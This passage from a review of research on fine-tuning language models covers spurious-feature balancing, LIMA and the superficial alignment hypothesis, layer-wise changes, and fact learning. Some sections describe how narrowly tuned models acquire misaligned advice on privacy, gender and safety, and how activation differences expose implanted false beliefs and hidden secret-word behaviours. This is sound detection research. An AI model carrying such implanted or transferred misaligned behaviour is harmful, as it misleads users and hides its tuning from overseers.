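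Suppose the shop's 200 reviews with "not", 180 of them negative, belong to a set of 1,000 reviews with 500 of each label. The uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing whether a review contains "not" lowers it to 0.87 bits, so the gain is 0.13 bits. If someone rewrites 160 positive reviews to include "not" but stay positive, each label has 180 reviews with the word and 320 without it, and the gain is zero. In one of the paper's examples, a film that viewers will find themselves "remembering" becomes one they "cannot forget".

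The full method has four steps:

1. Tune a model on the original data and use an earlier automatic method to list, in plain words, the biased features it has picked up.
2. Count how often each answer occurs with each value of a feature, and calculate the smallest number of edits that would even out the counts.
3. Have a language model make the edits, check each one, and give up on an example after three failures.
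4. Tune a fresh copy of the model on the edited data.

The first step matters most, because counting alone doesn't distinguish a biased feature from a good one. The automatic lists included features that are partly legitimate evidence, such as the word "tragic" for sentiment and similarity in meaning for judging whether one sentence implies another. Sun and colleagues edited only the first feature on each list: word overlap for the two tasks that compare sentences, negation for sentiment, and the fame of people and places for question answering.

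They used Llama 3.1 8B to edit the data, then tuned that model and Gemma 2 9B. In the table, MNLI and the Quora question pairs are tasks from the tuning data. SNLI and MRPC are the same two tasks with different sentences. HANS and PAWS are adversarial versions, in which the two sentences share most of their words whether or not the answer is yes.

| Test | Llama, original data | Llama, edited data | Gemma, original data | Gemma, edited data |
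|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3% | 83.8% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| SNLI | 71.2% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| HANS | 69.4% | 72.3% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| Quora pairs | 86.3% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| MRPC | 75.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| PAWS | 62.2% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| IMDB reviews | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.4% | 95.7% |

Removing a shortcut should cause a small loss on the tuning tasks and a gain elsewhere. The gains on the sentence-comparison tests exceed the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points. More direct evidence comes from HANS pairs where the right answer is "no". The model trained on the original data often gave that answer a low probability, and the edits made this much rarer.

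But the effects are small. After the edits, Llama still scored 20 points lower on PAWS than on the Quora pairs. PAWS may be harder, or the model may have learned to rely on overlap during pretraining, which editing the tuning data can't undo. The near-zero change on IMDB is hard to interpret, because the model was already right 95% of the time and the researchers had no adversarial test for sentiment.

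The edited data also contain text written by Llama, which could help for reasons unrelated to the features. Razor, a rival method, provides a partial check because it also rewrites examples but targets individual words. It raised Llama's HANS score by only 0.7 points and slightly lowered its PAWS score, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the gains on those two tests. The largest gain, Llama's rise from 44.7% to 52.8% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), is harder to explain. The more obscure answers in the edited question-answering data might be responsible, but the researchers edited all four tasks together, so their results can't show this.

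### The assumption of equally common answers

A feature can have zero information gain even when some answers are more common than others. If 70% of all reviews are positive, the word "not" has zero information gain as long as 70% of the reviews containing it are positive. Sun and colleagues also assume that no answer should be more common than another, so they require equal counts of each answer for every value of the feature.

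Their edits to reviews and sentence pairs keep the label, so they can't turn a 70–30 split into an even one, and the stricter rule can't be satisfied for such a dataset. The researchers avoided the problem by sampling equal numbers of each label for sentiment and both sentence-comparison tasks. A developer whose customers write mostly positive reviews would have to discard data to do the same, and would lose accurate information about how common each label is. In the experiment by Krishna and colleagues described earlier, balancing the Flipkart reviews lowered accuracy on film reviews.

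A feature that is uninformative on its own can also be informative when combined with another. For example, "not" might appear in equally many short and long reviews, with the short ones all labeled negative and the long ones all labeled positive. The word alone then has zero gain, but the word and the review's length together predict the label perfectly.

Chat data pose a bigger difficulty. The method for listing features needs tasks with a standard answer, so Sun and colleagues left the open-ended conversations in their tuning set unedited. Also, a trait shared by every response in a dataset, such as a teacher's tone, has zero information gain by definition because it has only one value, but a model can still learn it.

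### Right in one setting, wrong in another

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces such shared traits to the way developers choose data. If they keep only examples that read like good lessons, the choice brings in both the skill they want and the manner of a teacher, and the training loss doesn't separate the two. The paper describes a model's responses as a mixture over kinds of writer $k$:

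$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k).$$

Tuning raises $p(k\mid x)$ for the writer $k$ behind the data. On this account, the increase applies to every prompt $x$, including prompts on subjects absent from the data.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a shared behavior spreads. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training examples in each of three areas, giving appropriate advice or accurate facts. It also wrote 1,000 similarly worded test questions per area for which the same behavior would be wrong.

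- **Gender equality:** the training examples select animals by sex in farming and breeding, and the test questions concern people, for instance at work.
- **Privacy:** the training examples recommend keeping or sharing research data and open-source code, and the test questions concern data such as those of app users.
- **Physical safety:** the training examples describe animals leaping from cliffs or soldiers in combat, and the test questions ask what people should do.

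One training example advises a wildlife survey to keep its raw recordings because faint calls may become identifiable later. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should get consent before it keeps background sounds. Before tuning, Llama-3-8B recommended explicit consent. After tuning, it recommended preserving the raw recordings and counted it as an advantage that background noise can reveal when people are at home.

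A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each response from 0 to 100 for misalignment (conflict with human values). The table shows the share of responses that scored 70 or more, before and after tuning on the matching area.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% → 34.4% | 1.0% → 11.9% | 6.9% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% → 29.2% | 0.2% → 15.3% | 6.3% → 17.0% |
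| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% → 43.6% | 2.4% → 31.2% | 25.8% → 31.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% → 51.1% | 2.2% → 28.2% | 20.9% → 27.2% |

Bad examples in the training data don't explain this, because the researchers had removed the ones the same judge flagged, generally fewer than 1% of the data. The pattern also held when they set the misalignment threshold anywhere from 50 to 90. But the percentages don't estimate how often such a model would err in ordinary use, because the test questions were written to catch this particular error.

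### What the controls rule out

Bakman and colleagues tested each tuned model on the other two areas and on three general alignment tests to check whether the harm was a general decline in the models' values. Misalignment rose mainly in the area matching the training data. The largest exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose rate on privacy rose to 13.0% after training on physical safety, compared with 31.2% after training on research data. No tuned model exceeded 6.2% on the general tests, so a developer who ran only those would probably have missed the problem. The narrow effect is also evidence against the idea that tuning shifts a model's manner equally on every prompt.

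Shared vocabulary was another possible explanation, since the test questions were designed to resemble the training questions. The researchers reworded the test questions in several ways, once leaving out the 20 words that most encouraged the learned answers. Rewording generally lowered misalignment on questions about privacy and gender equality, but left it well above the original level. It had little consistent effect on questions about physical safety.

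Adding general safety data did not reliably help. Misalignment on privacy stayed high even with 4,000 safe question-and-answer pairs, four times the size of the training set. By contrast, 50 good answers to privacy questions brought the rate back to the original model's level, and 25 were enough for gender equality, but it is hard for a developer to know which questions to add. These results fit poorly with the buffering effect proposed in *DELIA*, in which a large amount of diverse data should correct biased features. They fit better with the learning-dynamics formula discussed alongside it, in which an example mainly changes responses to prompts that depend on the same weights.

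The tuned models could still answer well. When the researchers put good answers to related questions in the prompt, misalignment almost disappeared, except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. A general instruction to distinguish between contexts helped much less and sometimes made misalignment worse.

These training sets were artificial and uniform, so Bakman and colleagues also looked at Dolly, a public, human-written instruction-tuning dataset. They selected 391 examples whose responses choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Models tuned on these became more willing to choose between groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants to avoid. Tuning on 391 random examples had a smaller effect, even when the test questions were modelled on those random examples instead. Real data therefore contains examples that can cause context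 confusion, but this test doesn't show whether they do harm when the rest of Dolly is present.

### Similar questions, similar changes

To find out why the behavior carries over, Bakman and colleagues examined the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. A simplified layer with weights $W$ turns an input $h$ into the output $hW$. If tuning changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the output changes by $h\,\Delta W$, so similar inputs get similar changes.

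Suppose two numbers represent each question, and tuning adds 2 units of "keep the data" for every unit of the first number. A question about a wildlife survey, at (1, 0), gets 2 units. A question about a smart home, at (0.9, 0.4), gets 1.8 units, while one about cooking, at (0.1, 1), gets only 0.2.

The real models behaved similarly. Before tuning, test questions were almost as similar to the training questions as the training questions were to each other, and tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers added the average shift of the training questions to an untuned model's activations on the test questions, it gave misaligned answers more often than when they added a random shift.

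They also tried to prevent the transfer by subtracting the average activation of the test questions while training on the other examples. Misalignment fell substantially in most settings, but the models learned the training data less well. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary tuning, so some of the benefit may reflect weaker training. Stopping an ordinary run at a loss of 1.32 and measuring misalignment there would help settle this.

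### Traces of narrow tuning on unrelated text

Context confusion affects questions that resemble the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow tuning also leaves traces in a model's activations when it processes text unrelated to that data. They studied 33 models, each tuned for a single narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, and six had learned to play a game of hinting at a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

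The comparison works as follows:

1. Run the model from before tuning and the one from after it on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the first model's activations from the second's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each position. Whatever depends on a particular text mostly cancels, which leaves a constant shift.
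4. Translate the shift into words, by finding which tokens it makes the model produce, or by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes.

At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the tuning data. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With the shift added, that model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with advice to triple one's risk. The model trained on numbers offered a "cozy cat coffee" instead.

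As a test, the researchers gave GPT-5 these clues and let it ask the models five questions. It identified at least the broad purpose of the tuning for 91% of the 33 models. Without the clues, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't seem to have this effect. Minder and colleagues found a weaker trace after tuning on a moderately narrow field, and little or no trace after broad chat tuning. Their results therefore apply more to small, uniform tuning sets than to collections like Tülu.

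In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) use activation differences to look for side effects that nobody deliberately implanted. They collected 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models and measured how each one's responses to 1,523 safety prompts differed from those of the model it was tuned from. They then trained an add-on module that makes a tuned model describe whether it has become safer or riskier. The module also worked on models and kinds of risk that were not in its training data. They propose it as a first check that takes few resources, before full testing.

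### Removing the trace

A constant shift can lower the training loss. If every tuning document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by making baking words more likely everywhere, without checking whether a text is about baking. Minder and colleagues tested whether the traces worked this way by removing them. If $P$ picks out the part of an activation that lies along the shift, they replaced the tuned model's activation with

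$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{before}}+(I-P)\,h_{\text{after}}.$$

For instance, suppose an activation has two numbers and the shift lies along the first. If the activation is (2, 5) before tuning and (6, 7) afterwards, the result is (2, 7). The model keeps everything it learned except the change in that direction.

In three small models tuned on false facts, removing the shift raised the loss on the tuning documents. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss for Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama model, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. It slightly raised the web text loss for Gemma 3 1B. Tuning had changed that model's activations so much that replacing them along almost any direction did some damage, which hides the specific effect of the shift.

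This is good evidence that at least two of the models had overfitted to a theme shared by all their tuning documents. However, the documents were continuous text rather than request-response pairs, and the removal test did not cover the models trained on advice or games.

Minder and colleagues then mixed web text into the training. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 tuning documents weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 web texts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the tuning. For Llama 3.2 1B, even the smallest addition brought the trace down to the level of an untuned model, but the model accepted fewer of the false facts it was supposed to learn. This drop was smaller for the other two models. A faint trace doesn't prove that the bias is gone, and the researchers say they can't rule out further problems.

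Unrelated text probably works here because most web pages aren't about baking and so directly contradict the pattern. But unrelated text contains no evidence about whether a smart-home service should keep recordings, which may be why general safety data did so little against context confusion. Mixing in clean examples can even make the problem worse if they closely match the harmful ones, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues described earlier.

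### Which layers change

To see where tuning changes a model, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 tasks and compared it layer by layer with copies tuned on one task each. They concluded that layers 1 to 9 hold general representations shared by all tasks, layers 10 to 15 make the transition to specific tasks, and layers 16 to 32 refine the result.

Newer studies mostly find the largest changes near the output. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), change increased towards the output in 189 of 190 standard training runs. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2.

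Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern in Mistral 7B and in Olmo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose these families because both offer a version trained with SFT but no later reinforcement learning. In the largest model, the average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers, but the shift rose above 12 units over the last five.

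The pattern is less regular than these averages suggest. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of Gemma 2. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the measured change in emotion representations was 0.006 at layer 43, 0.088 at layer 44 and 0.176 at layer 45, the last. Without those final two layers, the late third of the model changed less than the early third. The average shifts in early layers were also nearly uncorrelated with those in late layers, so tuning seems to make largely separate changes in each.

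How much fine-tuning appears to change a model also depends on the measure used. Chopra tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and found that activations before and after tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at the three layers examined. He then passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each one down into a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one with 262,144 entries. After training on MNLI, the similarity between the two sets of features was 0.87 at layer 7 and 0.56 at layer 22. A cosine of 0.96 still allows an angle of 16 degrees, which is apparently enough to switch many features on or off.

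At layer 22, four of the ten disturbed features that Chopra classified after MultiNLI training concerned programming code, which has no obvious connection to the task. He also reports that safety training is unusual in disturbing early layers most, with 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method collected ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals only show that it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By overall similarity, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

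Swapping layers between the base and tuned models is a more direct test of which layers are responsible for a new behavior than measuring how much each layer changed, because a large change in a layer doesn't show that it caused the behavior. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models settle on their next-token predictions in later layers than base models do. Of the parts tested, the late feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, affected this delay most when swapped. Random changes to similar late layers did not reproduce the delay.

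For task performance, the evidence points to a different part of the model. When Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers in Olmo 2 13B, accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, too little to show which layers matter. They also divided each model into five blocks and trained selected blocks with LoRA, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly the same. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% after training only the second block from the input, compared with 28% after training all five. They chose the best of several configurations, which exaggerates the advantage.

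Training only the last block of layers worked poorly. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5% with only that block trained and 19% with all blocks trained. When the 13-billion-parameter model was split into ten blocks instead of five, its accuracy at recognising toxic text peaked at 47.7% with only the fifth block trained and fell to 38.2% with only the last block trained. If tuning only had to adjust the form of the answer, and the last layers controlled that form, training them alone should have worked about as well as training the whole model.

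## Experiments that separate format from knowledge and skill

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a few good examples are enough to turn a base model into an assistant, as they should be if tuning mostly changes the form of a model's answers. They named the idea behind this prediction the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

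### One thousand examples

In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses. Of these, 400 used answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 used wikiHow articles and 150 used responses to writing prompts on Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS. The requests covered many subjects, but the researchers chose and edited the responses to sound like a single helpful assistant.

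Crowd workers compared the tuned model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 new requests. They preferred GPT-4's response to LIMA's in 57% of cases and judged LIMA's at least as good in the other 43%. LIMA's response was judged at least as good as Claude's in 46% of cases and Bard's in 58%. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA's responses to those of a copy of LLaMA 65B tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

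When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT's grades for its responses stayed flat. Filtering the answers for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training data cut the model's failures in live chats from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model must already have had the ability to converse, because it could hardly have learned it from 30 examples.

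LIMA's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose during training, usually a sign of overfitting, but its responses got better. Because perplexity was a poor guide to quality, the researchers chose the final version by hand, using 50 held-out requests.

LIMA is good evidence that a chat assistant needs few examples. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, because human raters judged which response they preferred, often for advice or explanations that a large base model could probably already have written. Of the 50 responses that the researchers studied closely, 43 answered requests that had a training example in a somewhat similar format. A small dataset can also teach new facts, since one sentence is enough to state one.

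### Instruction following from incomplete training

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* gives the hypothesis stronger support by removing much of what instruction tuning normally supplies. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on LIMA's responses with the instructions left blank, so the data had no information about which response belongs to which request. In another, they trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title.

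They compared each model with a copy tuned in the ordinary way on LIMA's data. A language model picked the better of the two responses, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | An early Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses, no instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
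| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The base models could apparently match responses to requests. The untuned Llama model assigned a request's real response a higher probability than a response to some other request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning.

This explains how training without instructions can work. Suppose a base model is asked for a tiramisu recipe and scores three possible continuations: 1,000 for a list of further requests, 10 for a recipe and 1 for a poem. If training multiplies the score of everything that looks like an answer by 1,000, the recipe comes first, even though the training data never pairs recipes with requests for them. The researchers also checked whether the model could have learned the connection from responses that begin by repeating the request. Slightly under 10% of responses began this way, and removing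 the repetition left the Olmo model's win rate almost unchanged at 43.3%.

The models trained on one task mostly gave ordinary answers to other requests. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on arithmetic explained that some came from Native American tribes. Its answers often ended with "####" and a number, the GSM8K format for a final result. It used the rest of the arithmetic style only for requests that resembled arithmetic.

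Chess was the exception, since models trained on it produced chess games whatever the request. The researchers suspect that this is partly because chess openings are predictable. This could also explain why the mT5 model answered trivia questions with "True" or "False" after tuning on RTE. Models may be most likely to use a narrow format for unrelated requests when nearly all their training responses start alike.

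The researchers then replaced training with three handwritten rules that rescaled the base model's next-token probabilities. The rules gradually made ending the response more likely, made tokens already used less likely, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 chosen words. The Llama model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Leaving out any one rule reduced it to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules contain no information about recipes or US states, so the content of the answers must have come from the base model.

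Instruction data hidden in pretraining could have produced some of these results, although the developers of this Olmo model had not deliberately included any. The win rates are a more serious limit, because 24% is well below parity with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 1,000 examples, itself a low standard. The experiments show that general instruction following needs little from tuning, but they don't test whether tuning can add a skill that the base model lacks.

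### Tuned models and prompted base models

A base model can often do a task if its prompt includes a few solved examples, a method called in-context learning. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, asked whether instruction-tuned models can do anything beyond this. They tuned 90 models, starting from Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, on data from 37 language tasks. They compared the tuned models, which received only an instruction, with base models that received solved examples.

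The scores of the tuned models and the prompted base models had a statistically significant rank correlation, so both kinds of model tended to do well on the same tasks. On BIG-Bench tasks, which were unlike the tuning data, the tuned models failed to beat guessing wherever the prompted base models failed to. Both kinds of model also did badly on prompts in Scottish Gaelic and got worse when neutral labels such as "Input 1" replaced informative ones such as "Premise".

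A correlation between the scores of base and instruction-tuned models can't establish Bigoulaeva and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining limits both in the same way. If a base model scored 20%, 40% and 60% on three tasks and the tuned model scored 50%, 70% and 90%, the rank correlation would be perfect even though tuning had added 30 points to each score. Two unrelated models would also have correlated scores if both found the same tasks hard. Comparing tuned Llama models with prompted Mistral models would test for this, because shared pretraining could not explain an equally strong correlation between them.

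The shared failures on BIG-Bench are better evidence, but they concern only a few tasks that the tuning data did not cover. The tuned 13-billion-parameter model did best on tasks from its tuning data, less well on related tasks and worst on unfamiliar ones. A model that fails at a task missing from its tuning data might still learn it from examples, and critics of the hypothesis have tested this possibility.

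### More examples and better reasoning

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, chose tasks with checkable answers, including arithmetic, programming and questions that require combining two facts. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, and accuracy kept rising. With $D$ examples, the accuracy $P$ approximately followed a power law,

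$$P\propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, for instance from 30% to 48%. Another tenfold increase would raise it to 75%, and the next would take it above 100%, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

They then tuned Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's data or 1,000 examples of the task itself. The table also shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's responses to the other's.

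| Test and tuning data | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Arithmetic, 1,000 GSM8K problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Two-fact questions, LIMA | 21% | 20% |
| Two-fact questions, 1,000 similar questions | 36% | 57% |

When GPT-4o compared answers to arithmetic problems, it overwhelmingly preferred the chat-style ones, even though the model that wrote them was right less than a third as often as the other model. This seriously weakens the original support for the hypothesis, because preference tests can miss most of the difference between a model that reasons well and one that only sounds helpful.

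Raghavendra and colleagues separated format from reasoning by having GPT-4o classify the tuned models' mistakes. Format errors had largely levelled off after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as more examples were added. They also report that a model's total mistakes correlate more strongly with its reasoning errors than with its format errors, with $r^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.93 on arithmetic. That comparison adds little, because it uses four versions of one model and both values are high.

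Memorising test questions probably doesn't explain the gains, because accuracy followed a similar trend on GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K. But the training problems came from the same kind of source as the test problems, and they taught the model to break each problem into smaller questions. The model may have learned to reason better, or to more reliably use arithmetic it already knew. The results refute the prediction that a few examples are enough for every task, but they don't show how much of the final ability came from pretraining.

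### Changing only the output layer

Another way to separate format from skill is to restrict which part of the model can change. The output layer of a language model turns its final internal state into a score for every possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) trained an addition to this layer in a Llama 2 base model and left the rest of the model fixed. They trained it to minimise the KL divergence from the next-token probabilities of Llama 2's chat version to those of the modified base model. They use the term "superficial knowledge" for whatever the base model can gain this way.

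| Model | GSM8K | Toxicity score | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7% | 0.77 | 34% |
| 7B, base with a prompt showing the style | 4.9% | 0 | 41% |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 0 | 66% |
| 7B, chat version | 23.0% | 0 | 68% |
| 13B, base | 6.6% | 0.85 | 23% |
| 13B, base with a prompt showing the style | 17.7% | 0 | 50% |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 0 | 55% |
| 13B, chat version | 32.4% | 0 | 71% |

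The new output layer removed toxic responses and matched the chat version on a test of harmful requests. It recovered just over half of the arithmetic gain for the smaller model and about 62% for the larger one. It matched the chat version's probabilities almost perfectly for roughly the first ten tokens of a response, but less closely after that.

In one arithmetic problem, the new style helped the model but did not lead it to the right answer. The problem was to find the total cost of three dozen donuts, two dozen cupcakes and six dozen cheesecakes, priced per dozen at \$68, \$80 and \$55. The base model added the three prices and got \$203. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the cost of each item as \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The chat version followed the same steps and got the correct total, \$694.

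Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper changes in reasoning and the use of context. Their results show that the output layer alone is not enough. Similarly, training only the last block of Olmo 2 gave poor results. But a change in an earlier layer isn't necessarily a new capability, because it might only make the model use an existing method of addition more often. The output layer may not be limited to style either, since it has a separate weight for each pair of internal number and token.

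### Unfamiliar facts

Facts need separate treatment because a model that fails on a question may never have learned the answer, or may have learned it and not used it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions of the form "Where is Paris located?" by what the base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew before they tuned it.

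The researchers put each question to the base model with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. They divided the known facts into three groups, according to whether the most likely answer was right for every set, for some sets, or for none.

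The researchers then tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the unknown ones. When training stopped there, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to the model's test score. After 50 passes, the model had learned every training example, and the unknown facts had clearly lowered its score.

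They summarised the effect with a regression in which $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of learned known and unknown examples, each divided by the size of the whole training set:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u.$$

If half the examples are unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. The test questions concern facts that were not in the tuning data, so the model has become worse at recalling those facts. Gekhman and colleagues treat this drop as a measure of hallucination, in which the model gives a false answer as if it were true.

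The table shows models tuned on one group of facts at a time. The last column covers only test facts that the base model had answered correctly with every set of examples.

| Most likely answer before tuning | All test facts, early stop | All test facts, 50 passes | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
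| Never right, but some samples were | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never right, nor were any samples | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on facts it could not recall, the model failed on nearly half of the facts it had previously recalled most reliably. Surprisingly, the best training data were facts it could recall only some of the time. Training on these probably taught it to answer similar test questions more reliably, which would improve its use of knowledge rather than add to it.

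Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) obtained a more extreme result in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, using multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law. They collected questions a base model got wrong and tuned it on either the correct answers or its own wrong ones. Tuning on the wrong answers produced the better model in 45 of 48 comparisons, with an average advantage of 5 to 10 percentage points depending on the test. For example, Mistral 7B scored 29.4% on the history part of MMLU after tuning on correct answers to history questions, and 50.1% after tuning on wrong ones. It scored 67.7% after tuning on history questions it had already answered correctly.

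Ren and colleagues argue that tuning works best when it preserves what the model learned before tuning. Across their models, those whose answers stayed closer to the base model's tended to score higher, although the link was not significant for Llama 2 7B. Adding the required fact to each training question also raised the average score of models tuned on correct answers from 35.6% to 42.8%.

A bias in the training data could also explain these results. In the set with correct answers, the right option was never the model's first choice, so the model could lower its loss by learning to reject that choice. This rule would hurt it on every test question it would otherwise have got right. It would also explain why a mixture of correct and self-generated answers often worked best, since the rule doesn't hold for part of the mixture. To test this, researchers could train on answers that are neither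 correct nor the model's own. If those did as much damage as the correct ones, unfamiliar knowledge would not be the main cause.

Raghavendra and colleagues are more optimistic about teaching facts. They tried to teach Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. They used two copies of the model, the base model and one they had first tuned on reasoning questions about older facts. Each event had a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a harder one that required a second fact, such as who that artist's father is.

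| Model and source of the new facts | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base, no new facts | 8% | 12% |
| Base, tuned on the facts | 65% | 37% |
| Base, fact in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Reasoning-tuned, no new facts | 32% | 27% |
| Reasoning-tuned, then tuned on the facts | 81% | 55% |
| Reasoning-tuned, fact in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

They conclude that reasoning training helps a model absorb new knowledge, but much of the difference between the base model and the reasoning-trained model existed before either had seen the facts. Tuning on the facts raised the base model's score on direct questions by 57 points and the reasoning-trained model's by 49. Their gains on two-step questions were nearly the same, at 25 and 28 points. Reasoning training more clearly improved the model's use of facts given in the prompt, where the gains on two-step questions were 22 points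 for the base model and 44 for the reasoning-trained model. Both models still made up details of the events.

It is less clear why learning one fact should damage the recall of another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings from earlier studies. When a tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, its response imitates the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its tuning data. Newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. In both cases, the model learns something broader than the fact, as it does with a biased feature.

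Tuning can therefore add facts, which is evidence against the strictest version of the hypothesis. But it adds them slowly, and the model may become less accurate on other facts while learning the new ones.

### The shortest program that does the task

Part of the dispute over the hypothesis comes from words such as "capabilities" and "almost entirely", which different researchers read differently. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity measured in bits. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a score of $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that score:

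$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{length}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P,\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The model's own weights do not count towards the program's length. The hypothesis is that many useful tasks would need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

No procedure can calculate this minimum in general, so the researchers looked for short programs of three kinds:

- A program can store a prompt with a few examples and leave the model's weights alone.
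- It can store a training set and fine-tune the model on it before answering.
- It can store weights that someone has already trained, such as those that LoRA adds.

They shortened the first two kinds by using the model itself to compress the stored text. Text with probability $p$ under the model takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. For instance, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 take about $1+2+0.3=3.3$ bits. Text to which the model already assigns high probability therefore adds little to the length.

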